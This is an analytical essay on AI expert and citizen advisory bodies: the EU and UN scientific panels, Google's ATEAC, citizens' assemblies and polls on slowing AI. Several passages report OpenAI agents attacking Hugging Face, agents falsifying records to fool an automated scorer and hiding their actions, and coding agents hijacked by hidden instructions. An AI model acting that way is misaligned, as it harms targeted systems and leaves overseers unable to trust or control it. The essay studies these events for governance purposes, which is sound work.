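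In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) regrets the loss of the council and recalls that members were going to spend a whole day of their first meeting testing Google's policy on facial recognition. She says the people she talked to at the company seemed deeply worried about the technology. Google had told her it wanted members who knew things it didn't, differed widely from one another, and would say exactly what they thought but could still listen. These are sensible criteria for advisers, but Google applied them privately and presented a finished list, so its staff could not tell whether James was there for her knowledge, her politics or her connections in Washington.

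In designing the council, Google confused expertise with representation. A think-tank president was an odd choice if the council was meant to give technical advice, and eight people picked by Google could not represent the people affected by its products. The design would have been weak even if everyone had admired all eight members, though accounts of the episode focus mostly on the employees' campaign. Google expected no more than about four days a year from each member, which was little time to examine one of the world's largest companies. The council had no right to documents, and nobody had to respond to its advice. Google could also abolish it at any time, and did so in an editor's note on a blog post.

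### Access and capture

Developers hold most of the data that a committee needs and employ many of the people best able to interpret it. A committee can therefore lose its independence even if no member takes a bribe. Members may hope to work for a developer later, or they may soften a finding because the developer could deny them access next time.

The EU's rules bar panel members from being employees or contractors of an AI provider in any way that could affect their independence. Members must also publish their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives. The rules don't exclude people who used to work for a provider, or require members to wait before joining one after they leave the panel. Two current members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, are former OpenAI researchers. Excluding such people would make the panel look more independent, but it would know less about how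 a frontier company operates, so publishing their interests is probably the better choice. Requiring members to wait before joining a provider would deprive the panel of much less expertise.

*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests stricter limits on industry's role. Its central committee of 15 to 20 experts would have no direct ties to industry or government. Working groups, also of 15 to 20 people, could each include up to three specialists with industry ties, and companies could make their case through a separate advisory council. This would let the committee draw on industry's knowledge while keeping people with industry ties a small minority in each working group.

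Rules about who sits on a committee don't give it access to companies' information. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators also work by invitation. A company that expects a good result has good reason to invite evaluators, but one with something to hide can decline to. Only a legal right to information would give a committee access to such a company, and the EU panel's right is indirect and its requests can be refused.

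Committees that are independent of industry may still not be independent of one another. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU panel. He also signed both the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. He is one of the most cited scientists alive, and his colleagues greatly outnumber him on each body, but a minister who hears the same warning from all three should not count it as three separate opinions.

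### When experts disagree

Experts disagree most about the largest risks, where they have the least evidence, so a consensus on superintelligence is hard to reach. But a committee rarely has to settle the whole question. To issue a warning, it needs only enough suspicion to justify further investigation.

How much is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. Acting is worthwhile when

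p > F / (F + M).

A false warning wastes some weeks of a regulator's time. If missing a danger would be nine times as bad, the committee should warn whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. A mistaken block does far more harm, since a company may lose months of sales and patients or programmers may lose a useful tool. If that harm would be as bad as missing a danger, the committee should block only when the probability exceeds 50%. Between those two thresholds, it would be right to warn about a model but not block it.

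The usual majority vote can fail this test. Suppose 20 members of a 60-member panel put the danger at 40% and the other 40 put it at 5%. Their average is almost 17%, well above the 10% at which a warning is worthwhile. But if each member votes according to their own estimate, the warning loses by 40 votes to 20. The EU's rules partly allow for this, because 20 members are enough to request a developer's documents, which might change some minds. A lower threshold for the alert itself would be easy to defend, because the AI Office can close an alert within two weeks.

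Morse and colleagues would let governments on a 40-member advisory council record their dissent in footnotes to written reports. The council could also change a report's wording by a two-thirds majority. The footnotes are a good idea, but letting the council change the wording is risky because 27 governments could agree to remove a finding that embarrassed them all.

### Whether committees are too slow

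The EU's legislators completed the AI Act in June 2024. The Commission invited applications for the scientific panel a year later and appointed its members a year after that. About six weeks into the members' term, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel held its special meeting 81 days after OpenAI identified the agents as its own. The UN Panel published a brief on the incident in 63 days, and METR's investigators, who worked inside the company, gathered their evidence in six days.

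The EU spent most of its two years setting up the panel, and it won't have to do that again. A standing committee can also publish more often. The Safety Report's experts now issue shorter Key Updates between editions. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes these as an effort to keep decision-makers informed of new developments. Morse and colleagues want reports every six months, special reports on urgent subjects, and the right to publish preliminary drafts before any government reviews them. AI has recently progressed so fast that even six months is a long time between reports.

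The harm a slow committee does depends on whether companies may release a model before the committee decides. If they may, the public is exposed to any flaws in the model while the committee deliberates. If they must wait for approval, delay costs them money, which gives them a strong interest in providing the committee with good data and enough staff. Requiring approval is better suited to dangerous models, though it also gives companies a reason to press for a quick and superficial review. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement. An understaffed body that had to rule on every frontier model before release would probably either delay harmless ones or approve dangerous ones.

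### Questions of value

A committee might establish that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. But its members' training doesn't equip them to judge whether that risk is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, or who should bear it. The Safety Report avoids this problem by not recommending policies. A committee with the power to block models would find it harder to avoid, because blocking a model means deciding that its risk is too high.

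The usual approach is for a legislature to set the acceptable level of risk and for experts to judge whether a system meets it. This works fairly well for bridges and medicines, where engineers and doctors can calculate risks from long records of failures. For a new kind of AI, however, choosing which harms to test for and how to treat a danger nobody can quantify already involves value judgements. Under the EU's rules, for instance, somebody has to decide what counts as a risk at "Union level" before anyone can measure it.

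The Commission also receives ethical advice from a separate body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which issued *The next phase of artificial intelligence* in November 2026. Its members can identify value judgements hidden in technical standards, and may well argue about them more carefully than politicians do. But skill in moral argument doesn't entitle anyone to accept a risk on other people's behalf. Elected governments can claim that right within their own borders, but this does little for people in countries that have no frontier laboratory and no vote in the countries that do.

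## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Most governments have no frontier AI laboratory to regulate and few specialists who could assess one. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The United Nations created the Panel to give every government the same evidence. Its 40 members come from every region of the world. They can assess research and publish their conclusions, but they can't inspect a company, forbid a product or tell a government what to do.

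### How the idea became an institution

In December 2018, Canada and France announced a plan for an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The United States refused to join until 2020, and by then the plan had become looser. The resulting Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union launched that June, ran expert projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. It did not regularly assess the whole field, and China never joined. In 2024 it merged with the AI programme of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

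The idea of a climate-style panel returned after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), which set out design principles for one. The proposal came from seven people, including Amodei, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The panel would deal only with safety and security, have stable funding and avoid acquiring any power to regulate. It would also protect companies' intellectual property, so that developers would be comfortable sharing detailed information. This protection suited the industry, but it also addressed a real problem, because experts who see only published research learn about dangers late.

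Lennon recounts in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory group in 2023. The group's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel, and governments promised such a panel that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology.

Governments then argued about how much control to keep over the panel. Morse and colleagues describe a March 2025 draft with an advisory committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, and a committee of 20 experts, appointed by the Secretary-General. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly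 opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that big technology companies should have no influence over it.

The General Assembly established the Panel, a single body of 40 experts, in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Governments couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so they left these to the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. This protects the experts from interference, but it also meant that scientists, most of whom had never worked at the UN, had to design an institution while writing its first report.

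### The vote and the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats. In February 2026 Guterres nominated 19 women and 21 men, chosen for their expertise and to balance geography and gender. The General Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The members' three-year terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

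The United States called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This objection would be stronger if the Panel could make rules, but it matters a great deal politically because about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. Two Americans serve on the Panel despite their government's objection. Ukraine supported the Panel but feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. The Digital Watch article gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

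The co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. No country has more than two members. The table sorts all 40 members by nationality into the UN's regional groups and gives approximate populations.

| UN regional group | Members | Share of UN states | Share of world population | People per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 28% | 19% | 190 million |
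| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 28% | 57% | 470 million |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 12% | 4% | 110 million |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 17% | 8% | 165 million |
| Western Europe and others, including the US | 15 | 15% | 12% | 60 million |

Western countries have 15 of the Panel's 40 seats, about three times their share of the world's population. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000, have one member each. Relative to their role in the AI industry, however, the United States and China are underrepresented. Their institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, but they have only four members between them.

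### What the Panel may do

The resolution calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with shorter thematic briefs whenever the Panel sees a need. Members can therefore explain what is known about a danger and how well safeguards work, but they do not recommend particular laws. The Panel also updates the UN General Assembly up to twice a year.

The Panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and civil society. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second is due in New York in May 2027, when the Panel will present its next report, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

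The resolution confines both bodies to non-military AI. The Panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. This is a serious gap for anyone considering a moratorium, because military advantage is one of the main reasons a state might refuse to stop, and the Panel is not allowed to assess it.

### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Members met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. They organised their findings into seven domains.

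| Domain | Main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up. The best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Methods for evaluating models are not keeping pace. |
| Science, health, education and farming | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where local services can use them. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, with follow-up care already in place. |
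| The economy | Forecasts differ about tenfold. In jobs exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect. |
| Security and the environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. Demand for energy, water and minerals is growing. |
| Human rights and democracy | Further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and its false claims persuade people as well as its true ones. |
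| Culture, autonomy and children | AI serves only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages well. Abusive images of children made with AI are spreading rapidly. |
| Governance | More than 40 types of rules and other instruments exist, but hardly anyone measures whether they work. |

An experiment in Türkiye shows why the Panel repeatedly discusses how people use AI. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics, some with an unrestricted chatbot and some with an AI tutor that gave hints and worked in steps. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the chatbot did 48% better during practice and those with the tutor did 127% better. On a later test, students who had relied on the chatbot underperformed, while those who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm.

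In a more alarming case, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. An American laboratory could easily miss this mistake, which is a good reason to have experts who know which languages to check.

The Panel's central difficulty is what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The dilemma also applies to moratoria but doesn't settle whether to adopt one, since a government could respond by stopping development early or by paying for faster research. The Panel lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, how much it helps people create biological weapons and whether existing rules work.

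### Geneva and the September warning

The Panel published its report five days before the Geneva meeting, which left little time for a small ministry without AI specialists to study it. The full text came out in English and French, and the executive summary in all six UN languages. UN publicity said that more than 30 Panel members would attend the meeting, so delegates could at least question the people who had written the report.

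The Panel intended the report to be a common starting point for discussion. Delegates could use it to support their arguments, ask for work on new subjects or ignore it, but they could not edit it. They also did not have to accept its conclusions, as they might have had to at a treaty conference. The Panel has promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and to accept new tasks from member states.

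On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Panel followed with a much sharper brief on the attack on Hugging Face. It found that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

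The Panel offers two explanations for the attack. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which it can correct by isolating its tests properly. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better isolation will help only until agents become capable enough to plan ways around it.

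The incident supports the first explanation more strongly than the second. METR found that agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI later greatly reduced the fault in experiments using measures it already had. But the Panel also drew on wider research into agents that disobey instructions, and the British test had produced similar behaviour in models from two companies. "Unravelling" is a reasonable warning about where things are heading, but one attack can't show that safeguards in general have failed. The brief is more careful. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat uncertainty about that outcome as reassuring.

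The next day, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), an AFP story, reported that the Panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. The two messages are compatible, because someone can believe safeguards are failing without believing humanity is doomed.

### Compared with the climate panel

Governments designed the UN Panel quite differently from the IPCC, although people often call it an "IPCC for AI". The table also includes the alternative that Morse and colleagues proposed at Oxford in April 2025.

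| | UN Panel | IPCC | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40, who also draft the reports | More than 700 for the latest assessment | Central committee of 15–20, plus four working groups of 15–20 |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the annual report |
| Approval of text | The Panel alone | Governments agree on the summary line by line | Two-thirds of the council |
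| Time between main reports | 1 year | 6–7 years | 1 year, with working-group reports every 6 months |

Speed is the UN Panel's clearest advantage. A six-year assessment that appeared in December 2026 would have begun two years before ChatGPT. But the IPCC's long cycle gives outside scientists and governments time to find mistakes in several rounds of drafts. The UN Panel wrote its first report in about four months and released its September brief as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that the Panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Less scrutiny seems acceptable for a timely warning, provided that the Panel corrects its errors just as quickly.

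The Panel's size causes more trouble, because it has only forty members for seven domains, fewer than six for each, and their topics range from crop forecasts to deceptive AI agents. A small secretariat with staff from several UN bodies helps them. The people who assist with editing and drafting answer to the Panel on content and to a UN university on administration.

The two bodies differ most in whether governments approve their reports. In the IPCC, diplomats can delay or soften a sentence that embarrasses them, but once they have agreed to it, their governments can't easily dispute it. No one outside the UN Panel approves its reports. The Panel could therefore report that an American company's safeguards had failed without the US government's consent, but that government could ignore the finding without contradicting anything it had agreed to.

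### The Oxford trade

Morse and colleagues proposed a council meant to provide some of the benefits of government approval without the IPCC's delays. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to it for three-year terms. Each of the UN's regions would have three or four guaranteed seats, 15 to 20 altogether, and any state could compete for the rest. By custom, the leading AI countries would always have a place. The precedents are the 36-state council that oversees civil aviation and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

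The council would need a two-thirds majority both to approve the annual report and to change the experts' wording. The danger is that fourteen states could block approval, even though they would be too few to change the wording. They couldn't suppress all the findings, because the working groups would publish preliminary drafts without waiting for the council. But they could deny the main report the political backing that is the reason for having a council.

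Under this design, the United States might have taken a seat and recorded its dissent in a footnote instead of voting against the whole Panel. That would have had some value, but the US complaint was that the UN was exceeding its mandate, and it might have objected even more to a council of states. The UN's actual design favours scientific independence and relies on each report to win political support. This is probably the better choice while AI changes so fast, because findings that diplomats remove are hard to restore, and governments can still accept a report they did not help write.

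### Independence from companies and donors

Governments are kept away from the Panel's text, but that doesn't make the Panel independent of everyone else. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Yet according to Oweke, four of the 40 work mainly for big American technology companies. The Oxford rule against industry ties would have barred all four from the central committee, but not former employees.

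Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the report came with no declarations of members' interests. The report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. Dignum served on the UN advisory group that recommended the Panel, so the criticism comes from someone who supports the idea. She and her colleagues want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

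In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Panel's brief on Hugging Face, published four days earlier, had criticized OpenAI. Any donor influence is more likely to affect the Panel's choice of subjects than its treatment of a company. Tucker and colleagues had already found no explanation for why the preliminary report gave so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. The Panel could easily answer them by publishing its reasons for choosing each subject.

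They also object to how the Panel handles disagreement. Its mandate is to document disputes as well as consensus, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's true value lies in how quickly the members agreed. Agreement among experts from China, Russia, the United States and Iran is valuable, but without a record of who dissented and why, readers can't tell a finding that all 40 members hold firmly from one that 25 of them merely tolerate.

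This matters for a moratorium because the UN Panel is an obvious candidate to certify the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. The Panel would first need to publish a threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views.

### Breadth and depth

A panel that chooses members partly for their nationality will turn away some people who know more about frontier models than those it selects. The problem is worse because, as the Panel itself found, few organisations have trained such models, so most regions have hardly anyone with direct experience of training them. On a question such as whether an agent is concealing its reasoning, 15 specialists from three countries might well do better than 40 experts from more than 30 countries.

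Most of the Panel's questions don't require experience in training frontier models. That experience doesn't help anyone judge, for example, whether a clinic in Rwanda can use a diagnostic tool. Guterres also had 65 candidates for every seat, so he could balance regions without accepting weak candidates. The Oxford design handles the more technical questions well by seeking balance across its working groups as a whole, so the group on capabilities and risks could consist mainly of specialists while other groups drew more widely. The UN Panel could similarly invite outside experts to help with technical briefs.

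Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the report has a more basic flaw. It defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio concedes that the Panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". That statement is more useful to legislators, who can hold a company, but not a machine, responsible for a decision. The Panel could include developers in its definition without losing anything.

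### What advice can achieve

UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The choice was deliberate, and Suleyman and colleagues had recommended the same for the panel they proposed. A body that could block products would have attracted far more political pressure, and governments would probably have insisted on controlling who joined it.

The Panel's lack of any right to information is harder to defend. The Panel says that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill. Yet its own claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, as Tucker and colleagues observe. The EU's scientific panel can at least ask a regulator to demand documents. The UN Panel had to assess the Hugging Face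 attack from what others had disclosed.

The Panel's advice is most useful to governments that have no other source. A minister in a small country can now read an assessment that no AI company or great power wrote. But the Panel finds that most countries depend on AI systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. Knowing about a danger won't give such a country much leverage over a company in California. Many countries together might have some if they used the Dialogue to agree on what to demand before letting a product into their markets.

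The Panel also risks repeating others' work. Its preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, for several of its main claims about testing and deception. On those subjects, the Panel's report widens the audience more than it adds evidence. Morse and colleagues had suggested giving Britain's AISI a formal role in their risk group so that the two reports could eventually merge. The overlap is much smaller on farming, languages and children's rights, where fewer other bodies do similar work and the Panel's regional membership is most useful.

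### Whether members speak for their regions

The Panel's members do not represent their countries. This protects them from governments, but it also means that nobody in Nigeria or Brazil can instruct or replace the member from there. Members may also live outside their home countries. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. They may know their home countries well, but they don't depend on the hospitals or labour markets there as most residents do.

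This isn't a defect in a scientific body, because an expert who voted as farmers at home wished would be a poor judge of evidence about crop forecasts. Problems arise only if governments treat the Panel's regional balance as a substitute for consent. Guterres could make sure that a Senegalese scientist helped to estimate the risks of AI, but someone would still have to ask people in Senegal which of those risks they are willing to bear.

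## Giving the world's public a say

The people of Senegal would need representatives at a meeting about AI, and so would Americans, even though most of the leading laboratories are in the United States. OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. A global panel might represent people better, but how to choose its members depends on what "represent" means.

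### What it means to represent people

A panel can represent people by resembling them, with about the same mix of ages, incomes, regions and opinions. Organisers can approximate that mix by drawing names by lot, and no member then has to speak for anyone else. A panel can also consist of people who speak for groups, as a union leader speaks for workers. Or the public can authorise the members, by electing them or the government that sends them, and replace any who let the public down.

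A meeting can represent people in one sense but not another. The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The delegates had their governments' authority and many of the organisations spoke for groups, but a gathering that included over 60 ministers did not closely resemble the world's population.

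The proposals differ on who should speak for the public, often without acknowledging it. Landemore's global assembly would resemble the world's population and answer to no government. Gebru and colleagues wanted something closer to spokespeople for migrants, gig workers and artists. The 2023 open letter relied on governments, which at least in democracies have authority from voters. Under *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in 2026, major changes to work and society "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree", so an ordinary government decision would apparently not be enough.

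Most people who ask for a diverse global panel seem to want one that resembles the world's public. The UN Panel does so to some extent in nationality, but its members are all experts. A panel of ordinary people would resemble the public much more closely, but nobody would have authorised its members to accept a risk for anyone else. It can provide good evidence of what people would think if they had time to learn about the subject. That evidence isn't the same as consent, but it is useful to whoever has to decide whether the "strong public buy-in" called for in the Statement on Superintelligence exists.

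### How a citizens' panel works

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A typical one goes through six steps:

1. Organisers send invitations to a large random sample of households, perhaps 20,000 for a panel of 100. Most people ignore them.
2. A second lottery picks members from the volunteers, with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.
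3. Experts who disagree with one another brief the members and answer their questions.
4. Members discuss the issue in small groups, with facilitators who keep a few people from doing all the talking.
5. The panel writes recommendations and votes on them.
6. The government or company that asked for advice replies to each recommendation, ideally by a fixed date and with reasons for anything it rejects.

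The quotas matter because volunteers differ from the general population. Suppose 500 people volunteer, 300 of them with university degrees, in a country where 30% of adults have one. A simple lottery for 100 seats would pick about 60 graduates. Quotas would limit them to 30, so each graduate would have a 10% chance of a seat and everyone else a 35% chance. Quotas can't correct for differences that nobody measured, though. People willing to give up several weekends to talk about AI may be more worried or more enthusiastic about it than their neighbours.

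Some organisers change the later steps. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, participants answer the same survey before and after their discussions, and the organisers report how opinions changed. A stakeholder assembly invites people with an interest in the subject instead of choosing participants by lottery. The University of Edinburgh held a one-day stakeholder assembly with 99 people, and the resulting report recommends a citizens' assembly, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

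### Sharing out a hundred seats

A worldwide lottery in which everybody had an equal chance would produce a panel that few governments would expect. With 8.3 billion people and 100 seats, each seat stands for 83 million people. These are the shares of the six most populous countries, using rounded UN projections for 2026:

| Country | Population (millions) | Exact share of 100 seats | Whole seats |
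|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 17.80 | 18 |
| China | 1,413 | 17.02 | 17 |
| United States | 349 | 4.20 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 288 | 3.47 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 259 | 3.12 | 3 |
| Nigeria | 242 | 2.92 | 3 |

These six countries take 48 of the 100 seats. If seats are rounded to the nearest whole number, a country needs about 42 million people to get one, so more than 150 of the UN's 193 member states would have none. Under a pure lottery, Saint Kitts and Nevis would have a member on fewer than one in 1,600 panels. A proportional panel that gave one seat to Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would need about 830,000 members.

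The obvious remedy is to guarantee seats to regions or to groups of small states. This makes the panel easier for governments to accept, but it gives a Fijian a better chance of a seat than an Indian. Small island states can fairly argue that their interests differ from those of large countries. The organisers have to make a political choice, before the draw, about whether that justifies extra seats.

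A panel of a hundred people would represent the world's languages even less well. People speak about 7,000 languages, so the members could have at most 1.4% of them as first languages, and in practice far fewer. Tigrinya, with 7 to 9 million speakers, would be a member's first language in about one panel in ten. Members who share no language also need interpreters. Organisers who use AI translation to save money will serve Tigrinya speakers worst, because machine translation has confused antibiotics with insecticides in that language.

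### How far a small panel can be trusted

Even a perfect lottery produces some error. For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of the population that holds an opinion. The margin is largest when p is one half. It is then about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 10 for 100 people and 15 for 40 people.

If 60% of the world wanted a pause, a random panel of 40 people would have about a one-in-eight chance of lacking a majority for it. With 100 members the chance falls to about one in forty, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. Quotas reduce the error a little if they balance characteristics related to people's opinions. These odds do not apply to the UN Panel, because its 40 members were not chosen at random, so their votes would be almost no evidence of public opinion.

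A small panel can still be the better choice because its members can all discuss the question together, which a thousand people can't do. Its strength is the reasons its members give, and organisers can later check its conclusions with a larger survey.

### The exercises so far

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run some of the largest deliberations on AI. In October 2023 it gathered 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a deliberative poll on chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that most participants were willing to let chatbots seem human and use earlier conversations, as long as users knew.

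In October 2024, participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents at a second forum on generative AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they considered how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. These are reasonable questions for a company designing a product, but they would have left little opportunity to argue that Meta should not build such agents at all.

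*Democracy and AI*, by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, describes six rounds of the project's Global Dialogues in 2025, with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries. The project selects people by quota, uses AI to facilitate and translate their discussions, looks for statements that people with different views accept, and records minority concerns. It calls the Dialogues the world's "most ambitious and representative" system for understanding what the public expects of frontier AI.

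That may be true, but few comparable projects exist. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over six rounds and 70 countries, each round would include about 24 people per country, with a margin of error of 20 points for each country. The Dialogues can therefore provide some evidence of what people think worldwide, but very little about opinion in a single country such as Senegal. An online discussion also excludes the roughly one quarter of the world's people who are offline.

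A global citizens' assembly on AI was still a plan in 2026. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) records a March meeting at which campaigners discussed a "citizens track" for AI governance. They wanted a design by July and early contributions to the UN's Global Dialogue. They had a recent model in a global assembly on climate and food, which had just finished its international sessions. Researchers had earlier proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing. There is no sign that one on AI had met by early December.

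Smaller assemblies have met. In 2025, EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published the report of a citizens' assembly whose participants deliberated without using any AI. They asked that nobody be forced to use it and urged people to keep human friends.

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026, was quite different, despite its name. The Institute describes it as a one-day gathering of more than 650 "leaders & advocates". Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, lists speakers including the head of a teachers' union, an archbishop, two actors and a mother whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot. They could speak for a wide range of groups, but the Institute had invited people to push for human control of AI, so their agreement is little evidence of what the public thinks.

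### Whether any decision changed

The clearest effect of a public deliberation on an AI company's decisions is modest. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used in training Claude 3.

Meta's forums are harder to assess. Meta says its teams use the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", and the Collective Intelligence Project says institutions use its results to inform policy and deployment. Informing a decision could mean rewriting a policy or just reading a summary. There is no public sign that either series of consultations led a company to delay or cancel a frontier model.

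The Pro-Human Assembly had political aims, but there is little evidence of its influence. In his speech, Senator Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, but Trump and Xi's summit the following week produced a dialogue and an incident channel instead. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the Assembly. However, the heads of the biggest AI companies had endorsed a slowdown three days before the Assembly, which could easily have mattered more to her. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also announced their bill to pause advanced AI before the Assembly met.

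### What polls on slowing AI have found

Opinion polls don't give people time to learn about a subject, but they reach more people. Most of the polls on slowing AI come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The AP-NORC research centre surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

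The public's unease predates the summer's incidents. Public Citizen (2026) cites an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needed to slow.

The answer options in a poll strongly affect its results. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% chose "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. But Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Only 21% of Pew's respondents thought the pace was about right or too slow, against 35% in the AP-NORC poll, so some people who seem content with the pace may have no opinion.

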